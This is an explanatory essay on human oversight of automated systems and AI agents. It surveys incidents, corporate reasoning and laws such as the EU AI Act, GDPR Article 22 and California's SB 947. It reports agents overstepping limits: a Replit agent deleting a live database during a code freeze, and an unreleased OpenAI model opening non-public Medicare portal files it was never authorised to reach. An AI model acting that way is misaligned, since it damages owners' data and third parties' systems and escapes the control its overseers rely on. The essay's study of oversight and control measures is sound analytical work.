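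Brandwine also says that people, unlike agents, fear losing their jobs or going to jail. Amazon's labelled logs are meant to make employees think about how they deploy agents. Accountability of this kind is partly meant to prevent errors, so one could test whether it works by counting outages. Someone who values accountability for its own sake would want a person to be held responsible even if outages stayed the same.

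### How far to believe the reasons

Each company's stated view suits its business. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells the infrastructure for running large numbers of agents, and that customers would run fewer of them if a person had to review every action. Cloudflare recommends approval steps and sells them. Anthropic sells a coding agent that is more useful when it interrupts less, and it has published evidence that an automatic classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do. These interests don't make the claims false, and the evidence on inattention is good regardless of who benefits. But agreement among several companies should count for less than agreement among several independent researchers.

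Legal motives can also shape the reasons that organizations give. The Department of War had to defend its designation under a law about supply-chain risk, so its lawyers had reason to stress the danger of a model that refuses orders, whatever the department's original objection was. An employer might describe its approvals as a safety measure when it mainly wants a record that shifts blame to an employee.

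A reason is more credible when acting on it is expensive. Anthropic risked a large customer by holding to its two exclusions, and lost it, at least for now. The dispute may also have helped its reputation, since Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude, but the company could not have counted on that in February. The loss is good evidence that Anthropic meant to refuse but much weaker evidence of why, because refusing would have been just as expensive whatever reason Amodei gave. Someone who privately believed that machines should never decide to kill might still have argued from reliability, because a military customer was most likely to accept that argument.

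How a company behaves after circumstances change would reveal more about its reasons. A company that uses reviewers to catch errors should move them elsewhere once measurements show that they catch few, as Anthropic did when it made automatic checking the default for much of its coding tool. A company that wants someone to answer for each decision should keep a named approver even if that person rarely refuses anything. If a weapons system passed tests that Anthropic and the department had agreed in advance, and Anthropic still refused to let it select targets without a person, reliability could not have been its only reason.

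## Incidents with and without a human in the loop

Unlike paid tests and stated reasons, accidents show how checks fail when the damage is real. Three questions apply to each of the five cases below: what the people involved did or failed to do, whether a better check would have worked as well, and who was held accountable afterwards. The two older cases involve conventional software, but officials have had years to investigate them. The three recent cases involve AI tools, and some of their facts are still disputed.

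### Michigan's fraud findings

MIDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud program, compared the earnings that claimants and their employers reported, and treated a mismatch as fraud. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. The state wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payment by two. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MIDAS classed the difference as fraud without anyone looking at her file. She needed a year and a half to clear her name. In 2014 the state recorded over 26,000 fraud cases, more than five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment.

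MIDAS's rule was bad because a mismatch can have an innocent cause. Variation between runs was not to blame, since the rule was fixed and would have produced the same accusation against Martin every time.

The well-known error rates of 93% for automatic findings and 44% for those with human involvement come from different batches of cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state first reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The 44% comes from a later batch of 28,000 cases, of which the agency had reviewed only about half when the Associated Press (2017) published the figure.

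WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* gives the completed review's totals for cases that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator.

The investigators' catch rate still can't be calculated from the gap between 85% and 44%, because the review covered only cases that ended in a penalty and so left out any accusation an investigator had dropped. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations sent to investigators were false, and that the investigators upheld all 15 genuine ones. For false accusations to make up 44% of the upheld cases, the investigators must have upheld about 12 of them and stopped the other 73, or 86%. But the agency may have sent them the cases with stronger evidence. If only 44% of those accusations were false to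 begin with, the investigators may have stopped none. Either way, having a person involved was not enough, because nearly 10,000 findings that later proved wrong got past an investigator.

Those investigators could at least learn things that the database didn't contain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the human involvement as work by its staff and contact with the claimant. Martin didn't need an investigator, since a program that compared her pay over two weeks would have cleared her at almost no cost. But where the totals differ, comparing numbers can't show whether the claimant lied or made a mistake, so somebody has to ask.

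Senior officials, rather than reviewers, answered for MIDAS. In January 2017 the state moved the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to "special projects" (Associated Press, 2017). Later that month Wanda Stokes, who headed the parent agency, apologised in an interview with the Associated Press (2017). By August the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement of a lawsuit on behalf of about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The state could therefore compensate people for decisions that no official had approved, but some waited more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

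### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait when the destroyer's crew believed they had lost the steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its full account as *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). According to GlobalSpec's summary of the findings, a sailor transferring control of the engines to a second console had accidentally transferred the steering as well. The steering worked throughout, but the helmsman no longer controlled it. The crew were running the system in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against such transfers. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman reported the problem, and ten sailors died.

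People were operating the ship directly, so they were fully in the loop. They failed because they didn't know which of them had control. The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely, in a finding reproduced by PassageMaker. A separate report, described in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, said that several of the sailors on watch had come from a ship with very different steering controls and that nobody had made up for the difference. Airlines handle this better. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that pilots train in how each automated mode works and how it can fail.

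A safeguard that stayed on in every mode would probably have prevented the accidental transfer. The tanker had fewer people on its bridge than its owner's rules required, but the NTSB thought extra watchkeepers there were unlikely to have changed the outcome. The tanker's master didn't know about the destroyer's steering problem because the destroyer's crew never announced it by radio.

In November 2017 the Navy published its own findings and called the USS John S. McCain's collision avoidable (USNI News, *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report*, 2017). The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018. In June 2019 the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective operational oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures (NTSB, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating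 Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*). In August 2019 officials announced that the Navy would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls, according to Professional Mariner.

The plea and the NTSB's finding don't contradict each other, because a captain can be negligent on a badly designed ship. Sanchez also had far more authority than someone who approves an agent's commands. But he was in the moral crumple zone to the extent that he didn't design the console and had less power than the Navy over sailors' training before they joined his ship.

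### A deleted database and a disputed rule

In July 2025 an AI agent made by Replit, a company that sells programming tools, deleted a live database. *The companies cutting humans for AI*, by Triscritti and Kurtzig, reports that this happened during a code freeze and without human review. Triscritti and Kurtzig are technology executives who argue for building human experts into AI products, and they present the deletion as a result of leaving people out.

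A code freeze is a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, but this one evidently left the agent able to delete the database. A permission prompt would have given someone a chance to refuse, though it might have been a small chance, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command they saw. Denying the agent permission to delete live data would have prevented this whether or not anyone was paying attention. Triscritti and Kurtzig don't name anyone who answered for the loss.

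Amazon's problems in March 2026 led to a dispute about whether it had put more people in the loop. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that four serious incidents hit the company's retail website in one week. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, says that an outage on 2 March led to 120,000 lost orders and another on 5 March to 6.3 million. The Financial Times then reported the rule described by The Decoder, which requires a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues.

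Amazon denies that the rule exists. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the company's statement that less senior engineers do not need such approval. In a public reply, Amazon also called it "false" that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates the reply to 11 March.

A broader change is better documented. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its retail business. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Two people had to review each change, engineers had to document it in an approval tool, and an automated system enforced central reliability rules. The reset and Amazon's denial could both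 be accurate, because these rules would put more people in the loop for every change to a critical system, without applying specifically to people who use AI.

The reported reasons for the reset are operational. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Treadwell wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. An early draft of a document for his staff meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times. NDTV adds that AI models are non-deterministic and so disrupt processes that require complete accuracy every time. It isn't clear whether that explanation came from Amazon or from the journalists, but Treadwell did promise "deterministic" safeguards, along with others that use AI agents.

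Amazon says AI played a much smaller part in the outages. By its account, only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to "user error" and to systems that let the error spread further than it should have.

If that is right, requiring approval for AI-written code would have missed the problem, since no such code was involved. A senior engineer could have helped only by reviewing the engineer's action and knowing that the wiki was out of date. Limits on how far one mistake can spread would have reduced the damage even if the reviewer knew no more than the engineer. The larger outage, on 5 March, followed a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. An additional approval does little good if engineers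 can skip it, so the deployment software would have to reject unapproved changes.

The 90 days ended in June, and Amazon has not published outage figures from before and after. Even those would be hard to interpret, because companies tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month is then likely to be better whatever they do. The reset also introduced human review, documentation and automated rules together, so a fall in outages would not show which of them had worked.

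Amazon's later statements put more weight on results and technical limits than on approvals. In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* stating that engineers are best measured by long-term outcomes. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, wrote in November that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. In Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he compares a last-resort stop to a car's emergency brake, which nobody uses as the main protection on the road.

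### An agent in an Australian government portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The model was in an internal training and evaluation environment, and its task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When it had trouble finding the information, it took steps that nobody had authorised. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached medical records or data on individual patients.

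Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company's models had accessed government websites in ways they were not directed to, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*. None of the published accounts mentions anyone who approved the access, and nobody stopped it or noticed it at the time, so the human was, for practical purposes, off the loop. OpenAI learned of the access only in August, during a review of training incidents that it began after its agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face.

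People would struggle to approve each action at this scale. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is using its models to help review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. People could not read that much after the event, let alone approve it in advance. A technical barrier that limited the model to permitted sites would have been a better first defence.

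OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and an alarm goes off if a model misuses the internet. Kwon said this had enabled the company to tell the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Medicare warning had taken 84 days. But the alarm evidently didn't prevent the later incident. Putting a person on the loop helps the victim respond sooner, which is valuable, but preventing the access requires a control that acts before the model does.

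OpenAI was slow to answer for the Medicare access. It sent its warning to a publicly listed email address on 10 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the matter later that month. Kwon opened his appearance before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had declined to attend. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

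This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a company had to explain its conduct to a forum that could question and judge it. Sanctions remain possible, since the government is considering whether the access broke Australian law. Kwon could answer for OpenAI without having approved anything the model did. But the forum depended on the company to report itself, and Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. A named approver would not have solved that problem unless somebody had also been obliged to tell the Australians. The government is now considering a law that would require such reports, and OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome such a law.

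### Presence, power and information

Failures occurred both with and without a human in the loop. Nobody reviewed Martin's file, the Replit deletion or the model's actions on the Medicare portal. But an investigator handled thousands of Michigan's wrong findings, a full crew was operating the McCain, and an engineer acted on the bad advice at Amazon. Those people lacked something the job required, such as the right information or training on their console.

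Crootof and colleagues call it the "MABA-MABA trap" when people add a person wherever a machine is weak and mistakenly expect the strengths of both. The name comes from lists that divide tasks into those "men are better at" and those "machines are better at". They argue that a person and a machine working together create problems that neither has alone. The McCain is a good example, because the steering worked and the crew could steer, but the interaction between the two led to the loss of control of the ship.

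In each case, a technical measure such as a better rule, a safeguard or a narrower permission would probably have done more than another approval. Hindsight makes these measures look more obvious than they were. Once an agent has deleted a database, anyone can see that it should not have had permission to do so, but its owner may have had hundreds of permissions to consider beforehand. A person is most useful against failures that nobody has thought to block, and past incidents are a poor guide to how often those occur.

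### What never becomes an incident

A reviewer who refuses a disastrous command usually leaves no public record. In the following invented example, companies use human review mainly for dangerous work, and the reviewers are very good.

| | With human review | Without human review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stopped by a reviewer | 900 | 0 |
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |

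Human review stopped 90% of the harmful actions, but someone who read only the incident reports might conclude that it is useless, because they would find as many failures with a human in the loop as without. Reports of unreviewed agents causing havoc can also exaggerate how often agents need a person, because the damage that automatic checks prevent doesn't make the news.

Incident reports are even less informative about the values ground. If MIDAS had accused only people who had committed fraud, there would have been no scandal, no refunds and probably no lawsuit, but someone who believes that a person should decide such cases would have had the same objection. Michigan later gave the decisions back to its employees, but only after a wave of false accusations, so its choice doesn't show that officials considered automatic decisions wrong in themselves.

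Organisations also often assign blame before investigators have established the causes. Sanchez's plea came more than a year before the NTSB's report, and Moffett-Massey lost her post seven months before her agency finished its review. An apology or a dismissal can't wait for every fact, and OpenAI's delay shows the harm in waiting too long. But the search for causes can continue after blame is assigned. The NTSB could still trace the collision to the Navy's training and procedures because it was independent of the Navy. The public account of Amazon's outages, by contrast, rests on leaked documents and the company's denials.

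Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by recording near misses. If they logged each refused command and later judged whether the refusal was right, they could measure how often reviewers prevent harm and how often they only cause delay. The log would not include dangerous commands that reviewers approved but that happened to cause no harm, so someone would also have to examine a random sample of approvals.

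## Laws and official guidance: the reasons written down

A law that requires a human in the loop usually states its purpose in its articles or preamble. The statement is good evidence of which purposes lawmakers were willing to endorse, though some may have voted for the same clause for other reasons. It doesn't show whether human review achieves them, since a parliament can declare that reviewers will prevent harm without anyone having measured how much they prevent.

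### The EU AI Act: a check on the remaining risks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The aim of oversight, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". This is mostly the operational ground for human control. The article mentions in particular the risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Gaube and colleagues accordingly describe the overseer's task as dealing with the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. The task is hard. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed.

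The words "fundamental rights" leave some room for the values ground. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights begins with human dignity, so someone who thinks a machine's decision violates dignity could call it a risk to a fundamental right. But Article 14 treats such risks as something to reduce, as it does risks to health, and doesn't reserve any decision for a person. The Act's clearest statement of the values ground is in Recital 61 of its preamble, which allows AI to support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

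Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must deliver it in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

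Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each decision. An attentive person on the loop could satisfy every item if the system works slowly enough for the stop button to be useful.

It is also fair to blame an overseer when something goes wrong only if she understood the system and had the power to intervene. The weak requirement is awareness of automation bias, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to set clear standards for effective oversight, or for when an overseer recognises the bias. Inspectors could plant errors and measure the share that overseers stop, but Article 14 sets no minimum.

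The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, again gives an operational reason, that an incorrect match has significant consequences for the person concerned.

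If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and rightly confirms 90% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of false matches get past both, but 19% of true ones are lost. Two reviewers looking at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second will add less. Under the recital, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

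These duties do not apply yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore buy a hiring program in mid-2027, leave its design unchanged, and never come under Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The regulation also requires the Commission to request technical standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", and these standards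 could eventually define effective oversight more precisely.

### The GDPR: a claim for the person affected

Article 14 puts duties on companies but gives a rejected job applicant no right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

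The right to human review in Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to the accountability ground, because applicants can ask somebody to look at the case and answer for it without first showing that the machine was wrong. The GDPR's preamble also mentions reducing errors and preventing discrimination, so the right has an operational purpose too. The exception for consent counts against reading Article 22 as a strong dignity rule, because consent could not lift such a rule.

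The word "solely" is the obvious weakness, because a company might escape the article by having an employee press a button after each automated decision. Wilson and colleagues note a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn. It would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, rewarding companies for saying only that their systems had a human in the loop.

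The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA calculated her score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could deny having made one, and the lender might be unable to explain the score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

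After this ruling, a company can't rely on merely having an employee at the last step. But it may be hard to prove how strongly the employee relies on the score. As with permission prompts, a high rate of agreement isn't enough to show this. A regulator would also need to know what else the employee looked at and what happened when the score was bad.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what explanation people are owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. The right to this information is in Article 15 of the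 GDPR, but the Court connected it to Article 22, because people can't contest a decision they don't understand. The customer's claim to an explanation did not depend on anyone having approved the refusal.

The package that produced the AI Act's new dates also included a proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the package's GDPR amendments as still under negotiation.

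### American weapons policy: judgment without approval

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, explains that the phrase refers to wider human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require anyone to control it manually. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. The department may develop such weapons if senior officials approve, although the directive is often taken to require a human in the loop.

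The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, such as an attack on the wrong target. It supports this operational aim by requiring realistic testing and, for most new autonomous weapons, a senior review before development and another before use. It also serves accountability by requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It contains no principle that a machine should never decide to kill. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would therefore not by itself have ruled out the weapons that Anthropic refused to supply.

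The commander in this arrangement is like the officer in Sparrow's discussion of artillery, who doesn't choose where each shell lands but can answer for the order to fire. Whether the arrangement is adequate depends on how well the commander can predict what the weapon will do. The directive is less permanent than a statute because the department can rewrite it. In the defence act for the 2024 fiscal year, Congress required only that the department report changes within 30 days.

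### California: who may fire a worker

California's rule is narrower and stricter. CalMatters' legislative record *SB 947* (2026) shows that the bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. A human must make the final decision and have corroborating evidence.

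Requiring evidence is better than requiring only a signature. Suppose a program recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because scanner records show long gaps in her work. A manager who agrees after reading only the program's summary adds nothing, but one who finds out whether the scanner was broken has information the program lacked. The participants in the Zurich experiment had no such information. The law can therefore be defended on operational grounds even if managers are no better than software at reading the same data.

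It also serves accountability. An employer who relied "primarily" on an automated system must tell the worker in writing, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system mainly used. "Primarily" covers more than "solely", so an employer can't avoid giving notice by adding a token manager. Other provisions ban systems that predict a worker's beliefs, personality or emotional state. The ban applies even if a person approves the predictions, which suggests that lawmakers objected to the practice itself and not just to its errors.

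Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, presented it as a way to prevent abuses. In his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), he acknowledges that employers use AI to raise productivity and cut costs. His account leaves open whether an abuse means an unfounded dismissal, one that nobody will explain, or any dismissal by a machine.

Lawmakers made concessions to get the law passed. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to notice requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. The 2026 bill originally let workers sue for damages, but the legislature removed that right. Workers now depend on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $100 of a manager's time, an employer who cares only about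 that penalty would save money by skipping reviews as long as it expected to be fined for fewer than one in five. Other remedies and bad publicity raise the cost of skipping them.

### Singapore: approval where the stakes are high

Singapore has relied more on guidance than on legal duties. Its Model AI Governance Framework, updated in 2020, suggests choosing the level of human involvement by the probability and severity of harm, which form the two sides of a grid. For example, a film recommendation can go out without human involvement, while a medical diagnosis needs a person. The calculation of when a review is worthwhile follows the same reasoning, using the error rate and the size of the loss.

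In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a separate voluntary framework for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's permissions and tools, and to require human approval at significant checkpoints, for example before an irreversible action such as a payment or a permanent deletion. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight still works. One of its four parts aims to make humans "meaningfully accountable", mainly by dividing responsibilities among the people who build, deploy and use the agent. The framework therefore combines the operational and accountability grounds for human control, but doesn't expect one reviewer to serve both.

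The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Banks would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it, and apply stronger controls to the uses that rate highest. Human oversight is one of these controls, alongside testing and monitoring. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for both the ratings and the controls. This risk-based approach suits the operational ground for human control well but fits poorly with the values ground, because someone who believes on principle that a person should decide every loan application would not make an exception for small loans.

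The table compares the rules. The column on grounds is an interpretation.

| Rule | Must a person approve each decision? | Main ground | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Operational | Public authorities |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Yes, before anyone acts on a match | Operational | Public authorities |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Accountability | The person affected, public authorities |
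| Directive 3000.09 | No | Operational | The department itself |
| California's SB 947 | Yes, for discipline and dismissal | Operational and accountability | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors |
| Singapore's framework for agents | At significant checkpoints | Operational and accountability | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

These rules assume that the people they put in charge can do what is asked of them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) tested that assumption against research on how people use algorithms. Of the 41 policy documents he collected from around the world, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American tools that score the risk of crime or child neglect.

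Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. Green objects that most government algorithms in courts and child welfare already have a human making the final decision, so the restriction doesn't affect them. Green adds that agencies can evade it by having a person approve the machine's decisions without reviewing them. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards. By then the harm has happened, and many people don't know about the right or can't afford to use it.

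Another fourteen documents emphasise officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm. Green cites experiments in which people followed bad advice and rejected good advice, and in which racial bias affected how they used the advice. Police officers followed incorrect matches even though their job was to check them. But he acknowledges a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

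The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but Green finds three common elements: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers other information instead of depending on it. Article 14 has since put much of this into law. These conditions are sensible, but a judge may still lack the time or ability to meet them.

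Green concludes that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight that these policies ask for. That claim is too sweeping to cover all reviewers, because the pairs of readers in the London breast screening study removed most of the false alarms, though they also removed some correct recalls. His evidence does show that a government shouldn't assume its reviewers are effective without testing them.

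His other objection is that human oversight leads people to accept flawed algorithms. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court acknowledged the program's flaws and relied on judges to use their discretion. If judges can't tell the program's good predictions from its bad ones, that safeguard may not exist. Vendors and agencies can then blame the official who used the program.

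### Purposes other than accuracy

One could reply that Green judges these laws by whether they correct errors, which is the purpose of only some of them. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human in the loop, and correcting errors is just one. An official who hears a benefits claimant's objection and explains the ruling may give the claimant something of value even if the error rate doesn't change.

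The reply succeeds against anyone who would repeal Article 22 because human reviewers don't improve accuracy, but it is less successful as a defence of the reviewers Green describes. Reviewers who rubber-stamp decisions fail on the accountability and values grounds too, because someone who can't understand or change a decision can't properly answer for it or be said to have made it. Green also notes that policymakers invoke human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that human oversight advances them. Researchers could find evidence for some of those aims, such as whether claimants get reasons they can use, but not for the strong version of dignity, because on that view the human decision is itself what the person is owed.

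Green would still allow human oversight, but he would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable. The agency would then have to publish its explanation and obtain democratic approval before going ahead.

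This puts responsibility on people who have the power to reject the system and leaves contested choices to a body with the authority to make them. It is slower, and the public may approve a bad system or reject a good one, as Flint did with its program for finding defective pipes. An assessment before use can also go out of date when the cases or the model change, so an agency would have to repeat the tests.

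Later law has adopted part of the proposal. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the AI Act, describes a requirement that some organisations assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This applies to public bodies and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe their human oversight measures and notify a regulator of the results, but they don't have to win public approval or show that the overseers catch errors. The 2026 amendment reduces the paperwork by letting them refer to a data protection assessment they have already done.

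*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes emerging US state legislation that combines human review with impact assessments and agency oversight. Green, by contrast, wanted agencies to prove that human reviewers were effective before relying on them.

Nevada's plan for unemployment claims shows the difference. An impact assessment might record that a human referee will sign or revise every ruling the software drafts. Under Green's proposal, the state would first have to give referees drafts with known errors, allow them the planned five minutes for each, and publish how many errors they corrected. The state could use the software only if the public then approved it.
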